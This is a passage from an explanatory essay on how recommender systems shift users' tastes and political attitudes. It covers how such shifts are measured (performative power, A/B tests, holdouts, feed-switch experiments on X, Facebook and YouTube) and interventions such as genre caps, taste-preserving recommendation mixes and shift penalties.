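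Near-ties offer a partial way around this. Suppose two videos have scores of 0.501 and 0.500, and the platform puts the higher one on top. If the top video gets far more clicks across thousands of such pairs, its position is probably the reason, because the two videos are almost equally good matches. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a method based on such comparisons. The method shows how position affects clicks at the time, but not how months of recommendations affect tastes.

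A platform can learn more if it sometimes picks items at random and records the probability of each pick. An analyst can then estimate how current users would react to a different policy:

estimated click rate = average of click × (new policy's probability / recorded probability)

where "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. With 10% exploration, the all-A platform shows B in 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations and gets 350 clicks on them. To estimate the click rate of an all-B policy, the analyst counts each of those clicks ten times and ignores the clicks on A, which gives 3,500 out of 10,000, or 35%.

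The recorded probabilities matter when a platform explores unevenly. Suppose half of the users click on B 20% of the time they see it, and the other half 60%. The platform shows B in 5% of recommendations to the first half and 15% to the second. Users then click on 50% of the B items they see, although the average click rate across all users is 40%. Weighting each click by the inverse of the recorded probability of showing B recovers the 40%.

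However, the 35% in the first calculation measures only the immediate reaction to B. Once tastes have adjusted to an all-B feed, the click rate is 80%. To observe that, the platform has to show some people B for a long time, which independent random picks will practically never do. At 10% exploration, the chance of 20 B items in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. The platform has to randomize whole feeds instead, by assigning some people to a different recommender and keeping them there.

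### How far a firm could move people

Hardt and colleagues also define a measure of a firm's influence. Let z(u) be the data of user u as things stand, such as the hours they spend on some genre, and let z_f(u) be what those data would be if the firm took action f, such as deploying a different model. Performative power is the largest average change in users' data that any of the firm's available actions could cause:

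P = the maximum over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over all N users, dist measures the distance between data points, and E is the average over random outcomes. Because distances are never negative, changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. If an action moved half the users to the left and half to the right, the sum would include every user's shift, even if the average opinion stayed the same.

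The effect of any single action is a lower bound on performative power, P, because P is the largest effect any available action could have. If the data are the user's eventual taste for A, the all-A platform has a P of 0.5, because it could lower that taste from 0.7 to 0.2 by showing only B. An experimenter who tried only a 95% share of A would see a change of 0.025 and could conclude only that P is at least 0.025.

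Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example from web search, where online experiments found that consistently ranking a result lower diverted up to 66% of the traffic at the top position. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive when it ranks first or second. Suppose also that the effect is a fifth smaller at the second position. Applying the smaller effect to both positions gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, so Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. This estimate extends results from single users to everyone, which assumes that users don't affect each other's clicks.

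Performative power measures what a firm could still do, not what it has already done. The all-A platform has a performative power of 0.5, but it has raised the user's taste by only 0.3. In the model by Lin and colleagues, the platform has no power over tastes once everyone is exactly at one of the two opposite points, even though it has already changed those tastes thoroughly.

Hardt and colleagues caution that high performative power does not by itself establish harm. Regulators can use it to decide where to look more closely, but whether users are worse off needs a separate argument and depends on which outcome is measured.

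### Short A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its system and keeps others on the current one, often for only a few days or weeks. If the current system has already moved its users, both groups start with the same shift, and it cancels out in the comparison. The test measures only what the new version does to people the old one has already influenced. If tastes change slowly, a short test may find no effect on them.

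The two groups can also influence each other through the training data. In the earlier example, the user has a fixed taste of 0.4 for A, and the platform shows only A because it underestimates B. If the company tests 5% exploration on half of its users but trains both groups' models on the pooled data, the treatment group's clicks show that people like B, and both models switch to B. The control group's click rate is then 60%, and the treatment group's is 59% because it still sees A 5% of the time. The company would conclude that exploration lowers the click rate by one point, when it has raised the rate in both groups by about 20 points.

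Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found that it affected the results of a large A/B test on a global recommender. One remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's data, but then each model has less to learn from. Running the two groups in complete isolation is also often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025). As a compromise, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training both models on the pooled data and weighting each data point based on how likely it was to come from either group.

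### Long-term holdouts

A holdout is a group of users whom a company keeps off a system for months or years. If the system has changed everyone else and keeps them changed, the two groups should differ in tastes or beliefs even after the model has stopped changing. The comparison works best if the company assigns people to the holdout when they first sign up, because people assigned later bring any changes the system has already caused.

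*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a holdout in which Twitter showed posts in reverse-chronological order, without personalization, to a randomly chosen control group that included nearly two million daily active accounts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. This is strong evidence about what the algorithm distributed, but it doesn't show whether readers changed their minds, which a survey of users with and without personalization could have tested.

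A holdout can also fail to isolate people from the system. If its members get a simpler recommender trained on everyone's clicks, that recommender learns from users the main system has moved. If the main system has shifted its users by 0.3 and this leakage has shifted the holdout by 0.1, the comparison will show a shift of only 0.2. A chronological feed has no such model, but its readers still see posts by people who use the algorithmic feed and write for it.

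### Switching a feed off and on

Researchers can also withdraw the algorithm from people who have been using it. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment started.

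This may mean that the algorithms had little political influence, or that they had already influenced people and the effect persisted after the algorithms were switched off. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by also switching the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it. Suppose in the two-genre example, the algorithm shows only A and leads to a taste of 0.7, while a neutral feed shows both genres equally and leads to 0.45. If tastes move a tenth of the way toward their new level in each round, the predicted changes after five rounds are as follows.

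| | Switch on for users of the neutral feed | Switch off for users of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm has no influence | 0 | 0 |
| It has influence that wears off | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| It has influence that lasts | +0.10 | 0 |

Entrenchment belongs in the middle row because the shift lasts only as long as the system keeps producing it. Withdrawing the system should therefore reveal the shift, given enough time. But if tastes moved only a hundredth of the way in each round, both changes would be about 0.01 after five rounds, and a survey would probably miss them.

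In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) tested switches in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. They randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 users. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

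Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted an index of political attitudes 0.12 in the conservative direction. Switching it off changed the same index by only 0.02. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of the 0.12 shift. The results therefore look most like the bottom row of the table. Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the opposing one).

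| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

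In every row, people who switched the algorithm on ended up within two points of those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had already had its full effect on the long-term users. But the match could be a coincidence, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves, and only the comparisons between the first two columns and between the last two are randomized.

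Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people follow likely explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Switching the algorithm off does not remove these accounts. The shift can therefore persist even if no model retrains on the shifted users, and restoring the old feed may not restore the old population, although many convergence proofs assume it would.

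This evidence for a lasting shift is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. Some chronological users had presumably tried the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default. The experiment doesn't show whether X's model had reached a fixed point, and the effects on opinion measured in it may be specific to X in 2023.

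### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Other experiments keep the algorithmic feed but change its ranking, as the Facebook test on borderline content did. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. The sample was 1,256 US users in the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The extension reduced some users' exposure to posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility, and increased it for others.

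After ten days, less exposure had lowered affective polarization by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and more exposure had raised it by about the same amount. Less exposure also made people about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad while they were using the feed, but the researchers found no significant differences in emotion after the experiment. Milli and colleagues found that reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made people feel worse about their political opponents immediately afterward, but warned that it was unclear whether such effects last. An immediate reaction to a post is therefore weak evidence of an induced shift.

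These results are compatible with those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that swapping X's algorithm for a chronological feed had no effect on affective polarization. Reranking hostile posts is a different intervention. X could have the power to change how people feel about the other party even if its actual algorithm did not change this compared with a chronological feed.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the default ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that were compassionate, carefully reasoned or likely to appeal to both parties. Another added news from ideologically diverse sources.

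Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. That is about as much as it has widened in the United States every two and a half years, a comparison that makes the effect sound large. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

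Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured equilibrium effects, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That is plausible for habits such as time spent, but opinions may take longer to change. The extension also didn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. If the platforms had entrenched people's hostility, six months of a partial change might undo only some of it. Still, the result shows that attitudes hadn't become completely fixed after years of engagement-based ranking.

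### Video recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, one at a time, from four recommendations shown after each video. For some participants, three of the recommendations took the same side as the last video and one took the other side. For the rest, two took each side.

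The recommendations influenced what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with the slanted version than with the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. People choosing at random would have differed by about 12 points, because the slanted version offered more videos from one side. Policy attitudes hardly changed. The two significant effects, both in the same experiment, were conservative shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

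The survey could detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Among moderates, starting with a liberal or a conservative video had effects two to three times that size, so their attitudes could move within one session. This makes it harder to explain the null results by saying that earlier recommendations had already moved everyone as far as they could. Moderates had room to move in either direction, but the slanted recommendations had little effect on most of them.

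But participants spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site. If each session moved a person's opinion by 0.002, the experiments would almost certainly miss it, yet a hundred sessions could add up to 0.2 if the effects accumulated. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. The site also didn't retrain on participants' choices, so the experiments tested the influence of recommendations but not the whole feedback loop.

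### Audits with automated accounts

An auditor can test the live YouTube recommender with programs that pose as users. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022), automated accounts watched videos that promoted misinformation, for up to 30 minutes each, and then videos that debunked it. In some cases the auditors could detect a filter bubble after 20 videos. They cleared the accounts' histories between runs and checked that earlier viewing did not carry over.

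Liu and colleagues describe an audit by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which automated accounts began with the browsing histories of real users. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier viewing. This suggests that the recommender won't keep steering people back to their old viewing if they change what they watch.

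An audit that uses automated accounts doesn't show that people would switch to moderate videos. An automated account has no tastes and switches because it is scripted to. A person whose tastes have shifted may keep choosing extreme videos even when the feed offers others. An audit could therefore find that the recommender adapts to any viewer within a day, even if actual users are entrenched and keep watching extreme videos.

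### When everyone's feed changes

All the field experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while the rest of the platform stayed the same. If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, creators might change what they post and users what they share. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not measure these effects. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to make less divisive algorithms more effective, but their experiment can't test this.

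*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Retweets would fall by 1.5 per user on average but rise in about a third of the months, so a one-month experiment could get the direction of the effect wrong. In the model, users of the chronological feed can see only leading accounts that they have already retweeted, so it can estimate how their attention would spread across those accounts, but not whether the earlier algorithm led them there.

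## Changing the system so that it does not hold users in place

If an experiment shows that a system has shifted its users, the operator can change the recommendations or the model's training objective, and users can change what they click on. Some of these changes prevent or reverse a shift, while others only move the fixed point, so users settle somewhere else.

One simple change is to cap the share of the feed that one genre can fill. In the two-genre example, the all-A platform has raised a user's taste for A from 0.4 to 0.7. If no genre may exceed 80% of recommendations, retraining settles on 80% A and the taste falls to 0.6, only a third of the way back. A 55% cap leaves at least 45% of recommendations for the other genre, which is above the 40% exploration threshold. The taste first falls to 0.475, then retraining switches to 55% B and the taste settles at 0.425, close to where it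 began. Similarly, in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, changing the recommendation policy changes the profile at which a user settles.

### Recommendations that leave tastes where they began

Dean and Morgenstern designed recommendations to keep a user's taste in place. Repeatedly recommending any single item shifts the user's taste toward it, so their platform draws each recommendation at random from a mix of items whose effects on taste balance out.

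Let αᵢ be the probability of showing item qᵢ. On average, one recommendation changes the taste p to

(I + ηS)p, where S = the sum of αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ over all items

before the model scales it back to length 1. Here I is the identity matrix and η is again the influence of one item. Multiplying by this matrix again and again turns almost any vector toward the direction that S stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The platform therefore needs probabilities that make the user's original taste the dominant eigenvector. Finding them, or establishing that none exist, is a convex problem that standard software can solve efficiently.

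Suppose tastes have two dimensions and the catalog contains two items, one 30 degrees to each side of the user's taste. An even mix of the two stretches the original taste by 0.75 and the direction at right angles to it by 0.25, so the original taste is dominant. The user's affinity for each item is 0.87, while the platform could eventually raise it to 1 for one item by recommending only that item. If chance turns the taste toward one item, the mix tends to turn it back. With η = 0.01, about half of any deviation disappears in 140 recommendations on average. The same mix could also bring a user whose taste had already moved all the way to one item back to within a few degrees of the original taste after about 600 recommendations.

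The catalog has to suit the user. If the two items were 50 degrees to either side of the user, the direction at right angles would dominate, and an even mix would turn a slight lean into a large one.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that the user's taste converges to the target with high probability if each recommendation has less influence than the one before. With a constant η, the taste keeps fluctuating. With decreasing influence, the total loss, measured by how well the user's taste matches the original, grows only with the logarithm of time. But the theorem contains a constant that could be as large as 175. At that value, its bound on the drift in the 30-degree example is uninformative until the user has received billions of recommendations. The method may well work much sooner, as it did in the paper's simulated trials, but the proof doesn't establish this.

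The platform also has to know the original taste. If the items it has shown cover every dimension of taste, exact ratings can distinguish a user's original taste from any slightly different one, though perhaps not from a very different one. Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy ratings to future work. Noise would make the original taste hardest to recover for the users the platform had moved furthest. With η = 0.1, a user who started with an affinity of 0.1 for an item and one who started at 0.9 would both be within 0.05 degrees of it after 100 showings. Their later ratings would be nearly identical, so the platform would need ratings from before the shift to tell which taste to restore. If it treated their current taste as the original, it would preserve the shift.

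The same method can shift a user's taste toward any target for which the catalog has suitable items, not only back toward the original taste.

### Diversity requirements for preferences that adapt

A platform can require variety without knowing what each user originally liked. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a platform that shows a user a menu of k items out of n in each round. The user's history is the share of their past picks that went to each item. A preference model, which the platform doesn't know at first, uses this history to score every item, and the user picks from the menu with probabilities proportional to the scores. The platform earns a reward for each pick and tries to maximize the total while keeping the picks varied, as measured by entropy, which is highest when the user picks every item equally often.

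It is hard to choose a benchmark for the platform because early recommendations change what the user will pick later. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the average reward of the best fixed way of choosing menus, even when given the exact preference model. Some strategies yield high rewards only late, and only if the platform commits to them early in ways that it can't undo. The paper therefore uses a more modest target, the best sufficiently varied mix of items that the platform could get the user to pick regardless of their history. The algorithm's regret against this target grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so its average shortfall falls roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

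This result requires every item's score to stay at or above k²/n, where k is the menu size, n is the number of items, and the highest possible score is 1. With 100 items and menus of five, even the item a user likes least must score at least 0.25, which rules out strong dislikes.

The algorithm first offers the items that the user has picked least, until their history is nearly even. It then makes small changes to that history and measures how the scores change. This works only if the scores near an even history are enough to work out the scores at all other histories, a property that Agarwal and Brown call local learnability. Polynomials of limited degree, which can represent genres that reinforce one another, have this property. Sums of a few waves, which can represent passing phases, also have it. Neural networks built from straight-line pieces (ReLU networks) do not, because a piece that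 applies only to distant histories could have any slope.

The platform also cannot simply move users to those distant histories. Someone who has watched 1,000 films, none of them horror, has to watch 1,000 horror films before horror makes up half of their history. Making another new genre half of it then takes 2,000 more films. Each such move doubles the total number of films watched, so 20 moves would take about a billion.

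A diversity requirement can keep users from narrowing their consumption to a few items, but it doesn't preserve the tastes they arrived with. The algorithm would first lead a devoted jazz listener through the whole catalog, and that listening history would change the listener's preferences. Diversity measures can also backfire in other models. In Lin and colleagues' model, more even recommendations made opposing camps form faster.

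Agarwal and Brown also argue that diversity can serve the platform's own interest, because it makes the regret problem solvable. But the target against which regret is measured excludes narrow strategies, so a platform that happened to find a good one might earn more from it than from varied recommendations.

### Users who click less

Users can also intervene on their own behalf. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, add a social network to their earlier model of people who respond to opinion drift by clicking less. When a user clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion (weight α), their neighbors' opinions (β) and the recommendation (1 − α − β). When they don't click, the recommendation has no weight, and the other two weights are scaled up by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Each time the user's opinion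 is at least δ away from the original, they divide their probability of clicking by a number κ greater than 1.

If constant clicking would move the opinion further than δ, the probability of clicking is certain to fall to zero. As long as that probability stayed above some positive level, long runs of clicks would keep occurring, and each would move the opinion that far and trigger another cut in the probability.

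A user with no neighbors then returns completely to their original opinion, but one with neighbors returns only part of the way. Suppose everyone starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at 1, and α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. Neighbors who always click settle at 0.11. A user who clicks 90% of the time settles at about 0.02, and one who cuts back settles at about −0.78. The remaining shift comes from the neighbors, whom the platform still influences.

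Cutting back on clicking reverses most of the shift without the platform's cooperation, but in the long run the user gives up everything the platform offers. Users are better off doing this only if they care enough about keeping their opinion. They might give up less under a rule that let clicking rise again, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh suggest studying one. The reversal also depends on the assumption that people's original opinions keep influencing them at least as strongly as their neighbors do.

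One user's reaction barely affects the platform. In a simulation where the other 99 users always clicked, the overall click rate hardly changed, so the platform had little reason to recommend anything different. If many people cut back, the platform's training data would presumably come mostly from those who still clicked, and retraining would fit the model to them.

### Why optimizing after deployment does not protect users

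Chen and Huang replace repeated retraining with a direct search for the performatively optimal policy. Their algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then estimates the total reward of each variant in the environment that variant produces. It combines the estimates from many such pairs to decide how to adjust the policy. The number of evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated shortfall from the optimum. On a real platform, each evaluation would mean exposing people to a different policy and waiting for them to respond.

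With enough regularization, this removes the gap between the stable policy and the optimal one. But the algorithm maximizes the platform's reward plus a bonus for varied actions, so users' interests count only as far as the reward reflects them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a long-term optimum for populations that change slowly. This optimum minimizes the loss from deploying one model indefinitely, and that objective has no term for users either.

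In the two-genre example, reaching the optimum can make a user worse off. Suppose a user starts with a taste of 0.6 for A, instead of 0.4, but responds to recommendations as before. A platform that fits its first model to this user shows only A and continues to do so after retraining. Its click rate is 0.7, and its recommendations match the user's starting taste 0.6 of the time. The optimum is to show only B, which raises the click rate to 0.8 but lowers the match to 0.4.

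Protecting the starting taste requires a term for it in the objective, like the preference-shift penalty of Carroll and colleagues. For example, the platform could maximize the click rate minus c times the distance between the resulting taste and the starting taste of 0.6.

| Penalty weight c | Best share of A | Resulting taste for A | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.80 |
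| 0.33 to 1.4 | 100% | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| above 1.4 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.56 |

Only a heavy penalty leaves the user's taste unchanged, and it reduces the platform's clicks by 30%. The policy it produces is not a fixed point of ordinary retraining. A user with a taste of 0.6 would click on 60% of recommendations if the platform showed only A, so retraining without the penalty would immediately move the platform off the 80% mix.

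### What happens when an intervention ends

A company may withdraw an intervention because it costs too much or because an experiment is over. If users' tastes depend only on the current system, restoring the old model restores the old tastes. Restarting the old training procedure may not restore them, because the first new model will fit the tastes that the intervention left behind.

Temporarily changing the system's predictions makes no lasting difference when retraining has a single fixed point and converges to it from any starting point. Suppose a regulator requires the platform in the coin example to predict 50% for everyone for a year. Fans of the genre go back to watching 60% of the time. After the regulator lifts the requirement, three rounds of retraining bring back about 97% of the shift.

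If retraining has several fixed points, a temporary intervention can have a permanent effect, though not necessarily the intended one. The table continues the example in which the platform raised a user's taste for A from 0.4 to 0.7, and shows what happens when the operator lifts the cap and retrains.

| Cap on any one genre | Taste for A under the cap | Taste for A afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
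| 55% | 0.425 | 0.2 |

Under the 80% cap, the user still prefers A, so when the cap is lifted the platform goes back to showing only A. The 55% cap almost restores the user's original taste, but the user then prefers B, and without the cap the platform shows only B.

People may also respond slowly without being permanently changed. In the blended dynamic of *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, with α = 0.1, restoring an old model undoes more than 99% of an intervention's effect within fifty rounds.

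A temporary intervention can have a lasting effect if the effects of past exposure persist. Suppose instead that in each round a user's taste moves a tenth of the way toward the share of A they see, and nothing pulls it back. An earlier system has raised the taste from 0.4 to 0.7. If the platform shuts down, the taste stays at 0.7. If the platform first shows 40% A for thirty rounds and then shuts down, the taste falls to 0.41 and stays there.

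Returning to ordinary retraining could undo that reversal or cause a shift in the other direction. After ten rounds of the intervention, the taste is 0.505, so the retrained system would show only A and the taste would climb toward 1. After eleven rounds, it is 0.494, so the system would show only B and the taste would fall toward 0. Either outcome would leave the taste further from its original 0.4 than the shift that the intervention was meant to correct did.

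On X, the effects of past exposure seem to persist through the accounts people follow, and a chronological feed does not change those accounts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulates such a feed, which spreads users' attention more evenly across the leading accounts they already retweet. To reverse the effects of past exposure, a platform would probably have to get people to reconsider whom they follow, which the experiment on X did not test.
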